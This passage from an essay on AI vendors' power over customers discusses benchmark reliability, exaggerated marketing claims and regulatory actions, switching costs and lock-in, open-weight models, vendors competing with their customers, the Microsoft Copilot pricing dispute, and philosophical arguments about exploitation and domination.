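| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on one try but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. If Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 70 percent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It does much better because its errors cluster on particular questions. It tends to get those questions wrong every time, so asking again won't help a user who meets one.

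The stricter figure could also mislead. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the error rates are higher than they would be for everyday questions. Without a calculator, people correctly answered 90.8 percent of the original questions that remained after the researchers removed those many people had missed. The researchers did not ask people to answer each question four times, but if people's mistakes were independent and the related questions were equally hard, a person would get all four right about 68 percent of the time.

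Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, so someone who only types text will find the models more reliable. Kelly and colleagues ran the models at their highest reasoning settings, and at a low setting Astra's score on the stricter measure fell by 18 to 20 points. The scores in OpenAI's September announcement have a similar limitation. A note on the announcement, which Forlini quotes, describes them as "the maximum at any effort", so a subscriber who keeps the default setting may get less.

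### What users misjudge

People who use AI every day can misjudge it too, which limits how well they can correct a vendor's claims. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 percent. In fact, tasks with AI took 19 percent longer than those without it.

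That result applies to tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial later that year, and in February 2026 it reported that AI now seemed to save time. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. So the tools, or people's skill with them, had probably improved.

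The gap between perceived and measured time savings matters beyond programming. The surveys used to estimate what chatbots are worth, and the surveys of managers on whether AI had paid off, relied on respondents' own judgement of how much it helped them. If users generally overrate the time they save, those estimates are too high, but a 2025 trial with 16 programmers can't show that most users do.

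### Bold claims that came true

Vendors' boldest claims have proved right more often than their critics usually admit. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 percent in March 2026 to above 80 percent on the standard harness by November. OpenAI and Anthropic had long said their models would contribute to science, and in 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Latent Space's testers, who had early access to GPT-6 Astra, called it a fully capable AI engineer after trying it on every practical task they could think of.

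Forecasters with nothing to sell have often been too cautious. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's score on a set of competition maths problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 percent, and the best model scored 50 percent. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, accepted that the model seemed to be a genuine advance but denied that its ARC score proved AGI.

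Independent tests of paid work also show progress. When researchers launched the Remote Labor Index in 2025, the best AI agent completed only 2.5 percent of the index's freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models can complete substantially more. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's model "almost" AGI and says its remaining weaknesses are no longer about simple errors. The image questions in Humanity's First Exam suggest that some simple errors remain.

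Outsiders also correct vendors quickly. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, and a day later Forlini reported that OpenAI had changed its figures. But outsiders' work depends partly on vendors. Running GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness cost $26,098, and some vendors' terms forbid benchmarking. Marcus complained that enthusiasts but not sceptics could try Astra before its launch, which he considered sound marketing but often misleading.

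Testers also frame results. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, introduced a test of valuable work on which the best model scored 12 percent. A journalist who wanted to make AI look weak could quote that figure as easily as OpenAI can quote 100 percent.

Vendors therefore have less power over expectations than the third premise of the case against them implies. Their power is greatest where users can't check the answers themselves.

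### Official action on exaggerated claims

American law can treat some literally true claims as deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission considers advertising deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. In 2024 the agency accused DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

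Another case centered on the choice of test. Workado advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy. In 2025 the FTC alleged that the tool's developers had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing, and that it was right 53 percent of the time on general text, barely better than a coin toss. Workado agreed not to make such claims without evidence.

Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. Supporting that claim with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error. In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures. If OpenAI had to do the same, Reuel and Hardy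 would have the number of questions they were looking for.

Larger companies' claims have been challenged too. Apple advertised a more capable version of its assistant Siri in 2024 and then postponed it, and customers sued. In April 2025 the advertising industry's own watchdog recommended that Apple either stop describing unreleased features as "available now" or make clear that they weren't yet available.

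These cases involved specific, checkable claims. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), but a court would probably treat much of that as puffery, the legal term for boasts that no reasonable buyer takes literally. A chart that compares two models under different conditions, however, is specific enough to test. The FTC has long held that small print can't make up for a misleading headline, so a footnote about the harness might not be a sufficient defence.

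## Dependence: what it costs to leave a vendor

A customer who finds that a vendor has exaggerated can leave, as long as leaving costs less than it saves. The fourth premise of the case against vendors is that leaving is expensive.

Switching costs are the money, time and work a customer loses by moving to another vendor. A customer is locked in when these costs keep her with a vendor even though a rival offers a better deal. Renewals alone can't show how common lock-in is, since customers who stay because they prefer the product also renew.

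### How a switching cost turns into a higher price

Suppose a small accounting firm pays for an AI service, and a rival offers an equally good one for $80 a month. Moving would cost the firm $600, mostly in staff time spent rewriting instructions and checking that the new model reads invoices properly. If the firm expects to need the service for 24 months, it can spread the $600 over that period:

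highest price the present vendor can charge = rival's price + switching cost / months of use

$80 + $600 / 24 = $105

At any price below $105 a month, the firm saves money by staying. Over the two years, the vendor can therefore collect up to $600 more than the rival would, the full switching cost. The vendor could also keep charging $80 and let the service get worse, as long as the firm values the lost quality at less than $25 a month.

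When a vendor retires a model, its customers have to adapt to a replacement whether they stay or leave, so only the extra cost of moving to a rival discourages them from leaving. If adapting to the vendor's new model costs $400 and moving to the rival's costs $600, the extra cost is $200, and the highest price the vendor can charge falls to about $88. A vendor that retires models often, as OpenAI does, therefore gives its customers regular chances to leave at a lower extra cost.

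The rival can also cover the $600 through a discount if it expects to earn the money back later. Vendors compete hardest for customers who don't yet depend on anyone, so a low price now may be followed by a high one later, which is one possible reason for selling at a loss.

### Why interchangeable models are a poor business

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur (2026) write that moving between models currently costs very little, and they think vendors will try to make it cost more for that reason. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, where Kapur is a visiting fellow.

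Their argument starts from what economists call the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two vendors can each produce a million tokens for $2, and customers can't tell their models apart. If one charges $3, the other can win all its customers by charging $2.90, and they go on undercutting each other until the price reaches $2. So an industry can make no profit even if it has only two vendors.

Real markets usually avoid the paradox, because products differ or sellers tacitly agree not to compete on price. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models come unusually close to meeting its conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar ability, and customers can compare them on hundreds of benchmarks. The companies also have similar costs, can serve customers anywhere and can change prices at will. Routing software, which passes requests to whichever vendor the customer chooses, removes most of the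 work of switching APIs.

They also looked at six older industries that needed huge investments. In the late 1990s, telecom companies increased the capacity of their networks 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and shareholders lost about $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as net profit, although businesses of every kind have gained from cheap flights. Cloud computing companies avoided such poor returns by making it costly for customers to leave, and advanced chipmaking avoided them because one company, TSMC, has almost no competition.

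Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton thinks regulation, rather than the economics of infrastructure, kept railway, electricity and telephone companies from taking more of the value. If he is right, those industries are a poor guide to AI, where far fewer rules limit what a vendor may charge.

Could vendors accept thin margins and make up for them in volume? Narayanan and Kapur calculate that they couldn't. They start from projections that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume that the industry has to earn this back in five years with a net margin of 5 percent:

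annual revenue needed = investment / (years × margin)

$4 trillion / (5 × 0.05) = $16 trillion

$8 trillion / (5 × 0.05) = $32 trillion

The larger figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. The smaller is roughly 150 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together would earn in a year at their third-quarter 2026 pace.

The calculation probably overstates the problem. Net margin is normally what a company keeps after deducting each year's share of the cost of its buildings and machines, so a company with a 5 percent net margin is already recovering its investment. If that deduction took half of revenue, $1.6 trillion a year would recover $4 trillion in five years. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites J.P. Morgan's far lower estimate that $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products would give investors a 10 percent return on $5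 trillion of infrastructure. Even that is six times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn, and vendors won't reach that revenue by selling tokens at cost.

### Products that are harder to leave

Narayanan and Kapur expect vendors to sell products built with models instead of the models alone. ChatGPT and Claude Code are early examples. Vendors have also begun to sell agents that work inside a company's own records, and to send engineers to redesign customers' work around AI. The most ambitious version is the "digital worker". In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which may be the first such product from a major AI company. An agent that worked with every team would pick up knowledge nobody had written down, and could become "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired".

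Memory is the most obvious thing that would keep customers from leaving. A product accumulates their conversations, documents, custom instructions and routines, which may be hard to move even if the underlying model is easy to replace. For now, though, most of a large company's data sits in older systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which AI vendors don't control. If open standards let customers swap one vendor's agents for another's, AI vendors may never accumulate that memory.

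Contracts raise the cost of leaving more directly. A customer that has prepaid for a year, or promised to spend a certain amount, loses money by leaving early. Big companies have purchasing departments that can refuse to sign unless the company can take its data when it leaves, but a ten-person firm on standard terms has nobody to do this.

Dependence from habit builds more slowly. People who write or program with AI every day may get worse at doing it unaided while they get better at using one vendor's tools. Narayanan and Kapur also cite attachment to a model's personality, with GPT-4o as their example, though those customers wanted to keep a model that the vendor wanted to stop offering. They add that people who buy work they can't judge, such as legal advice, tend to stay with a name they trust. The same may be true of AI-written reports, in which case customers would be slow to switch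 even if switching were free.

Once customers depend on a product, its vendor could charge for results instead of tokens, for example by charging a fee for each customer complaint an agent resolves. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect this soon, because both sides could cheat. Customers could pack several problems into one complaint, and vendors could close complaints without solving them. App stores have done little to keep customers from leaving so far. Narayanan and Kapur consider OpenAI's store of custom GPTs unsuccessful, and OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs.

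This is a forecast, and the evidence for it is mostly that vendors are trying to create lock-in. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to compete with Microsoft and Google, which already sell these customers office software. But the forecast explains why investors tolerate such large losses. Narayanan and Kapur agree with Kshirsagar that building so many data centres so quickly makes little economic sense without the promise of lock-in.

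### Whether scarcity or a runaway lead would change this

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects vendors to keep high margins because computing power will remain scarce. Narayanan and Kapur think new data centres and more efficient software will end the shortage. They cite the American railroads as a precedent. Up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity, the railroads returned an estimated 15 percent a year, counting indirect benefits. Many of the companies went bankrupt after capacity caught up with demand.

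Even a lasting chip shortage might not help AI vendors much, because the chips' owners could take the gain, as Anthropic's expensive short-term computing contracts suggest.

Others expect one company's models to start improving themselves and leave every rival behind. Its customers would then have no comparable alternative, and switching costs would hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapur call this highly implausible and add that governments and investors need a plan in case it doesn't happen. They are right that a plan is needed, but their claim of implausibility is less secure than it looks. It relies on how close the leading public models are to each other, and outsiders can't tell whether one company's unreleased models have pulled ahead.

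Public models may also differ more than the benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI found a wide gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on its own staff's work, despite their similar benchmark results. A customer who discovers such a difference will pay more for the better model even without being locked in. Narayanan and Kapur may therefore underrate vendors' ability to avoid becoming commodity suppliers by selling a better model.

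### How dependent customers are now

Most users have alternatives they already know how to use. Respondents in the Stanford survey used 2.6 AI products on average. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) found that 80.4 percent of business leaders' organisations used more than one model and 38.4 percent used at least four. The share using more than one ranged from 69 percent in manufacturing to 91 percent in technology companies.

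The business survey deserves less weight than those figures suggest. Only 0.5 percent of recipients responded, which implies about 65,000 invitations for 323 usable answers. The recipients had all signed up for the mailing list of a Harvard institute that studies digital technology, and such people are more likely than most to try four models. Asoni and colleagues disclose that three of them have advised technology firms on AI competition cases, including Microsoft on the investigations into its partnership with OpenAI. Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after they collected the data.

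A bigger problem is that counting products doesn't measure switching costs. A designer may have accounts with three chatbots but keep two years of client notes in only one. A more useful measure would be how many customers leave when one vendor raises its price and the others don't.

Organisations had fewer alternatives in cloud computing, where 47.4 percent used more than one provider. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a choice of models can hide dependence on shared infrastructure. A company that reaches three models through one cloud provider still depends on that provider for all three.

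The rapid change in market shares suggests that business customers are not locked in. Brookings cites an analysis by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. OpenAI had led two years earlier.

But in a market growing this quickly, a leading vendor can lose market share without losing customers. A vendor whose share drops from half of a $10 billion market to a quarter of a $40 billion one has doubled its sales. The change in shares shows that new spending went to other vendors, but it is weaker evidence about whether old customers could leave. The steep rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers is also ambiguous, since they could be spending more because they like the product, because they depend on it, or both.

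### What customers learn about one model

A company that builds on a model learns which instructions the model follows reliably and where it tends to fail. Burkhardt and Rieder thought that this knowledge transfers poorly to other models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematical model of vendors' prices around this idea.

Their model has two periods. In the first, a vendor sets its fee and decides how much documentation and how many tools to publish, and a customer adapts the vendor's model for an app. In the second, a rival vendor appears and the customer chooses between the two. The customer's experience makes it cheaper to keep adapting the first vendor's model. The first vendor's documentation and tools also help, but some of them make the rival's model easier to adopt too.

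The vendor's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns. If the customer learns little, the vendor can't profitably keep it, so the vendor publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If the customer learns more, the vendor keeps the high fee but publishes less, which makes leaving harder. If the customer learns a great deal, the vendor cuts the fee to encourage heavy use of the model, and relies on the customer's experience to bring it back in the second period. A low fee can therefore be a way to make the customer more dependent later. The vendor has a harder time keeping the customer when that experience carries over to the rival's model.

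Xu and colleagues derive the consequences of know-how transferring poorly, but don't measure how well it transfers. That probably depends on the kind of know-how. The accounting firm could use its file of 200 difficult invoices to test any model, but its instructions that stop the present model from confusing American and European dates might be useless with another. A firm that spends its time collecting test cases rather than writing instructions for one model will find it easier to leave.

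### Open-weight models as a way out

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer raises prices, changes its rules or goes bankrupt. On 24 July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. Open-weight models attract plenty of interest. Xu and colleagues cite figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

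The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That gap matters a lot to a company that needs the strongest coding agent available, but hardly at all to one that uses a model to sort emails. Narayanan and Kapur think open models are good enough for a growing share of uses. They also report Nathan Lambert's forecast that companies at the frontier of knowledge work will pay high prices for the leading vendors' products while everyone else makes do with open models.

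An open model is usually free to download, but running it costs money. Suppose a server powerful enough for a large open model rents for $20 an hour, and a vendor charges $4 per million tokens. The server would cost $14,400 for a 30-day month, enough to buy 3.6 billion tokens from the vendor. A translation agency that needs 50 million tokens a month would pay the vendor $200, so renting its own server would make no financial sense, even before paying someone to maintain it.

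The agency can instead pay a host, which keeps its servers busy by serving many customers. Several hosts may offer the same model, so the agency can switch hosts and keep the model it knows. It needs to check each host's output, since Gao and colleagues found that some hosts' answers differed from the published model's.

An open model can also hold down a closed vendor's price even when nobody switches to it. Suppose a host offers the accounting firm an open model for $30 a month, and the firm thinks its present service is worth $40 a month more than the open model. The open model is then as attractive as a $70 rival that matches the present service. With the same $600 switching cost, the present vendor can charge at most $95 a month instead of $105. That limit would rise if the open model fell further behind.

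This way out depends on someone continuing to publish good models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, studied 2.2 billion downloads from the site. Google, Meta and OpenAI once accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads, but their share has fallen steeply. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, those from Chinese developers drew 17.1 percent of downloads and those from American developers 15.8 percent. Individuals and online communities accounted for most of the rest, often by adapting or compressing a large company's model. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because a company may download a model once and run it for a million customers.

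Developers can also stop releasing model weights. Xu and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of its Llama models until 2025, but not those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. People who downloaded Llama still have it, but it will become increasingly dated, and they can't count on Meta to release the weights of a successor.

Running an open model at home is also getting harder. Longpre and colleagues found that the average downloaded model was 17 times as large in 2025 as in 2020, although compressed versions have become much more common. Leaving a closed vendor doesn't solve the problem of secrecy about training data either. Models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

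Open weights therefore help developers and hosts the most, and users on free plans the least. A developer can test an open model in an afternoon. Someone who has only used a chatbot through an app may not know that open models exist, and would lose the app's memory and tools by moving to one.

### Vendors that compete with their customers

Some customers depend on a vendor that is also their rival. Cursor, a popular coding tool, runs largely on Anthropic's models. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, which does much the same job. Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot have roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together hold over 70 percent of it, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights cited by Brookings. In February 2026 Anthropic added tools for legal and financial work, and the share prices of Thomson Reuters and RELX, which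 sell software to those professions, fell sharply.

Vendors' terms let them turn away some rivals. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Read literally, this covers Cursor. Google bars developers from using its services to develop competing models, and OpenAI has a similar ban on using its models' output. Brookings concludes that all three can cut off competing apps, but the clauses it quotes from Google and OpenAI protect their models and don't mention apps.

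Anthropic has used its power to refuse service. In 2025 OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access. Its chief science officer explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". That is a fair point, since few companies would willingly supply their main competitor, but Windsurf did not yet belong to OpenAI, and the purchase later fell through. Anthropic was also promoting Claude Code to the same programmers at the time, as Brookings notes, so competition with Windsurf could also explain the decision. Windsurf's customers had no part in the deal but lost a model they had chosen.

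A vendor can also weaken a rival without cutting it off. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when this would pay. In his model, one supplier sells access to an AI model to several app makers and also runs an app of its own. Customers compare apps by price and quality, with some random variation in taste, and quality has two ingredients:

quality of an app = α × q + (1 − α) × e

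Here q is the quality of the supplier's service to the app, including its speed, reliability and the features it allows. The app maker's effort is e, and α is the weight of the supplier's contribution. The supplier sets its fee and the quality of service for each app, and the app makers then decide whether to use the service.

If the supplier gives a rival slower service, some of the rival's customers move to the supplier's own app. The rival also has less reason to improve its app, since it has fewer customers to please. On the other hand, some rivals will leave and stop paying fees. The supplier ends up giving its own app better service than its rivals get when:

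α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is what the supplier gains through its own app. This gain depends on the app's profit margin m, its market share S and each rival's share s. The right side is the fee income at risk, where p is the fee, ρ is the probability that a rival uses the supplier at all, and η is the percentage by which that probability falls when service gets 1 percent worse.

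If rivals can't switch to another supplier, η is close to zero, the right side almost vanishes, and the supplier profits from treating them worse. If they can leave easily, η is large and unequal treatment costs the supplier more than it brings in. A high fee also protects rivals, because the supplier loses more when one of them leaves. The supplier can treat rivals worse without raising its price, so a regulator that watched only prices would miss it. Rivals would also struggle to prove it, because they can't see the service that the supplier gives itself.

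The supplier can create the same gap by improving its own app, so the result is less sinister than it sounds. Suppose the supplier has half the market and each rival a tenth. Then 1 − S is 0.5 and s is 0.1, so five-sixths of the gain on the left comes from better service for the supplier's own customers and one-sixth from worse service for a rival's. The better service benefits users of the supplier's app, even though it hurts competitors.

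Besanson acknowledges that the real market has three large suppliers and that routing software makes switching between them easier. He thinks the model applies best where a company has built its product around one supplier's features. He estimates that Anthropic has the most reason to discriminate in coding agents, because Claude Code competes with tools that run on the same API. Several of his inputs are judgements, and a motive isn't evidence that any vendor has slowed a rival's service.

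A vendor that refuses to serve a rival hurts it only if the rival can't find an equally good supplier. Brookings doubts that cut-offs would work at present, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that can power a coding tool. However, all three also sell coding tools, so an app maker that leaves one competitor may end up depending on another. The main alternative to all three is cheap Chinese open-weight models, which start-ups already use but in-house developers at large companies mostly don't.

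### Copilot and the hidden cheaper plan

Millions of people pay for generative AI because a company added it to something they already used. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Australian home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. It raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Existing subscribers would pay the new price at renewal.

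A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the company's two emails and a blog post led about 2.7 million customers to think they had to pay more or cancel. They could also have kept their existing features, without Copilot, at the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan, but Microsoft showed that plan only to people who had selected "Cancel subscription" and gone on to the next page.

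If all 2.7 million customers had yearly plans and renewed at the new price, Microsoft would have collected an extra A$108 million to A$135 million a year. Some of them would have chosen Copilot anyway. The extra A$50 a year is about A$4 a month, much less than the typical American user would want for giving up AI tools for a month. But a subscriber who was happy with a free chatbot gained little from a second assistant.

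Microsoft's power here came from Word and Excel more than from Copilot. A family with ten years of documents in Microsoft's formats and cloud storage won't move everything to save A$50. As Narayanan and Kapur point out, bundling also makes it harder for other AI vendors to compete, because an assistant included with software people already pay for seems free.

In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) apologised to Australian subscribers and admitted that it could have told them more clearly about the cheaper Classic plan, but it still contests the lawsuit. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out Microsoft's defence. Microsoft admits that neither its emails nor its October blog post mentioned Classic. But it argues that subscribers expect software to keep changing, that the emails told them how to manage or cancel their plans, and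 that another post in January 2025 did mention Classic. It also calls Classic a "retention offer", which a company may reasonably keep for customers about to leave.

Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments, because courts will ask what an ordinary reader would have understood from the emails. The court had not ruled by July 2026. Regulators elsewhere have followed Australia, including Italy's competition authority, which opened an investigation in June 2026. Reuters' *Italy regulator probes Microsoft over 'Microsoft 365' price hike* reports the authority's view that the practice could count as aggressive because it limited customers' freedom of choice.

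The British regulator, the CMA, opened its own investigation into Microsoft on 27 July, has made no finding and plans an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). British customers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026).

Microsoft's phrase "retention offer" describes the economics well. A company that knew how hard it was for each customer to leave would charge more to those who found it hard. Microsoft couldn't know this, but customers who clicked "Cancel subscription" showed that they were willing to leave, and they got the old price. Everyone else paid up to A$50 more for a plan that many of them had not asked for.

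The apology email worked in a similar way. Microsoft offered to refund the price difference, but only to eligible subscribers who switched to Classic by 31 December 2025. Anyone who also missed that email kept Copilot and got no refund.

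## Justice: when unequal power is wrong, and what would reduce it

The first four premises of the case against AI vendors are also true of surgeons and airlines, yet hardly anyone thinks surgery or air travel is unjust for that reason. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, and makes every decision while the patient is unconscious. An airline sets the timetable, and its passengers can't inspect the engines or get off mid-flight. Both also do a lot to shape what people expect of them.

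So premise 6, that the vendors' position is unjust, doesn't follow from the others. Critics need a principle under which the vendor does wrong and the surgeon doesn't. The most promising difference is that surgeons and airlines have to answer for what they do. A surgeon needs a licence and the patient's consent, and can lose the licence for bad work. An airline that cancels a flight in the European Union with less than two weeks' notice generally owes its passengers compensation, as well as a refund or another flight.

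### Unfair shares, exploitation and domination

One side of a deal has a complaint about unfair shares when the other side gets too much of the value the deal creates. The student who gained $30 from her chatbot while the vendor made $8 has no such complaint, since an equal split would have given her only $19.

Exploiting someone means using their weak position to make them accept worse terms than they otherwise would. A person can be exploited and still gain a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a lost hiker in a desert who has to pay a seller $1,000 for one bottle of water. If she would have paid $1 million to stay alive, she gains $999,000 and the seller gains less than $1,000, but the seller still seems to have exploited her. Estimates that consumers gain far more than they pay therefore can't show that vendors treat them fairly.

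A better test is what the hiker would have paid if she could have chosen between sellers. John Locke used a similar test in the seventeenth century. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. But he allowed a merchant to sell corn for more than usual in a town near famine, as long as that was the going price there and buyers could afford it.

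By Locke's test, a vendor that raises everyone's price because chips are scarce isn't exploiting anyone. The accounting firm, however, would pay an extra $25 a month only because moving to a rival costs $600, which looks more like Locke's example of overcharging a ship in distress for an anchor. The extra charge would seem less unfair if the vendor had given the firm an equally large discount to sign up.

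The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this definition to AI. Pettit's school of thought, republicanism (unrelated to the American party), treats freedom as the absence of such power. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone, but who is still unfree because the master could interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference, which leaves him better off but no freer. A chatbot user who has learned which wordings avoid a refusal is in a far milder version of the same position.

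### A generous vendor

Suppose a vendor gives everyone its best model free. A donor pays for the computers, so the vendor shows no advertising, makes no profit and doesn't train on anyone's conversations. The service is worth thousands of dollars a year to its users. The vendor may change or end it whenever it likes, without notice or explanation, though it has been considerate so far.

This vendor takes nothing, so it can't be taking an unfair share. It isn't exploiting anyone either, since most philosophers agree that an exploiter has to benefit. But users can still object that it dominates them. A tutor who has built her lessons around the model could lose access to it at any time, and she can't make the vendor give a reason or reconsider.

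The power to end a free service is a serious form of domination only over people who depend on it, and more so if the vendor encouraged them to. A defender of the vendor could reply that ending a gift isn't interference. If a neighbour drives you to work every morning and then stops, she has done you no wrong, and it would be odd to call her your master. That seems right if you can take a bus instead, but it is less convincing if you sold your car because she encouraged you to rely on her.

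The power to change the service is harder to excuse. The vendor could make its model slightly favor one political party, and users would struggle to notice. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, points out that a tiny influence on each of many people can add up to a lot of power over all of them. If the change swayed one user in a thousand, a vendor with a billion users would have swayed a million people, which is plainly interference even though the service is free.

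Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how likely interference is, rather than on whether it is possible. On their view, users would have little to complain about if a vendor were certain to stay kind. Republican philosophers reply that the aim is to reduce the power itself, however kindly it is used. The dispute matters less in practice, because nobody can be certain that a company will stay kind. Lazar notes how quickly Twitter's intentions changed with its leadership in 2022. Both sides can therefore support limits on vendors, though Carter and Kramer have more reason to be lenient with a vendor that has a good record.

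### What the power is for, how it works and who holds it

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks that anyone who exercises power through computing systems has to answer what the power is for, how they use it, and what entitles them to have it. Someone with good purposes has answered only the first question.

The "how" question is about procedure, and Lazar takes its standards from the rule of law: those with power should treat like cases alike, people should be able to understand and challenge decisions, and it should be possible to remove those who persistently misuse their position. The "who" question is about authority. Lazar's example is the contact-tracing software that Google and Apple designed for phones during the COVID-19 pandemic, which protected privacy but couldn't support health workers' manual tracing. Lazar thinks democratic health authorities should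 have made that tradeoff, even though the companies may have struck the right balance.

A surgeon can answer all three questions, but the generous vendor can answer only the first. Real vendors do somewhat better on procedure, at least in individual cases. Under its European terms, OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to find violations, and it can respond by removing content, limiting features or closing an account. Users can appeal to OpenAI's own staff, but they have no comparable appeal when the company retires a model.

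Lazar's "who" question would be too demanding for most products. A small recipe app, for example, doesn't need its users' authority to refuse questions about politics. Lazar accepts that the demand grows as an institution becomes more pervasive and important in people's lives. ChatGPT, with 1.2 billion weekly users, is much closer to the contact-tracing case than a recipe app is, but he gives no threshold, and it is hard to see what one would be based on.

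### Replies about consent, competition and safety

Vendors can answer the complaint about who decides (premise 1) by saying that users agreed to the arrangement. Consent carries some weight, since a bank that negotiated its contract with good lawyers can hardly object to a clause it accepted. But the hiker also agreed to pay $1,000, so consent doesn't rule out exploitation.

Whether consent rules out domination depends on what people agreed to. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions, but he would if he could change those instructions himself, as most AI vendors can change their terms of use. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI EU Terms of Use* notes that anyone who keeps using the service after a 30-day notice period counts as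 having accepted the new terms, although some European countries may require more explicit consent. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) argues that under EU consumer law, when a vendor cites benefits to justify a change, consumers should receive those benefits, or the vendor should at least intend them to, and consumers should know about them.

Competition is the usual answer to the claim that leaving is costly (premise 4), and it limits domination as well as prices. Pettit objects to a doorkeeper who can close a door "more or less without cost", but a vendor that loses customers whenever it treats them badly bears a cost. If that cost made no difference, republicans would have to say that every corner shop dominates its customers because it might close.

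However, competition can't punish a vendor for changes that customers don't notice, and the power to make such changes is the generous vendor's most worrying one. Competition also does little about practices that several leading vendors share, such as training on consumers' conversations by default, and it may not last. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that fines and slow court cases have failed to restore competition in search and social media, so authorities should act before a few companies control AI. Chatbots have weaker network effects than social media, so the warning applies better to cloud computing and to assistants that companies bundle with older software.

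Safety justifies a lot of central control, because someone has to be able to block a dangerous request or withdraw a faulty model at once. It doesn't follow that the people in control should answer to nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on republicanism gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which has wide discretion over monetary policy but has to use it for known goals and by permitted means. Similarly, a vendor could withdraw a dangerous model immediately and explain the decision to an outside reviewer afterwards. It could show the reviewer details that would help attackers while keeping them from the public. Safety also doesn't justify decisions a vendor makes for other reasons, such as OpenAI's wish for a simpler menu of models.

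### Which remedy fits which complaint

The table lists six remedies, the complaint that each would mainly address if it worked, and what it would cost.

| Remedy | Main complaint | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right to cancel after a harmful change | Exploitation | Refunds, and slower improvements if vendors become cautious |
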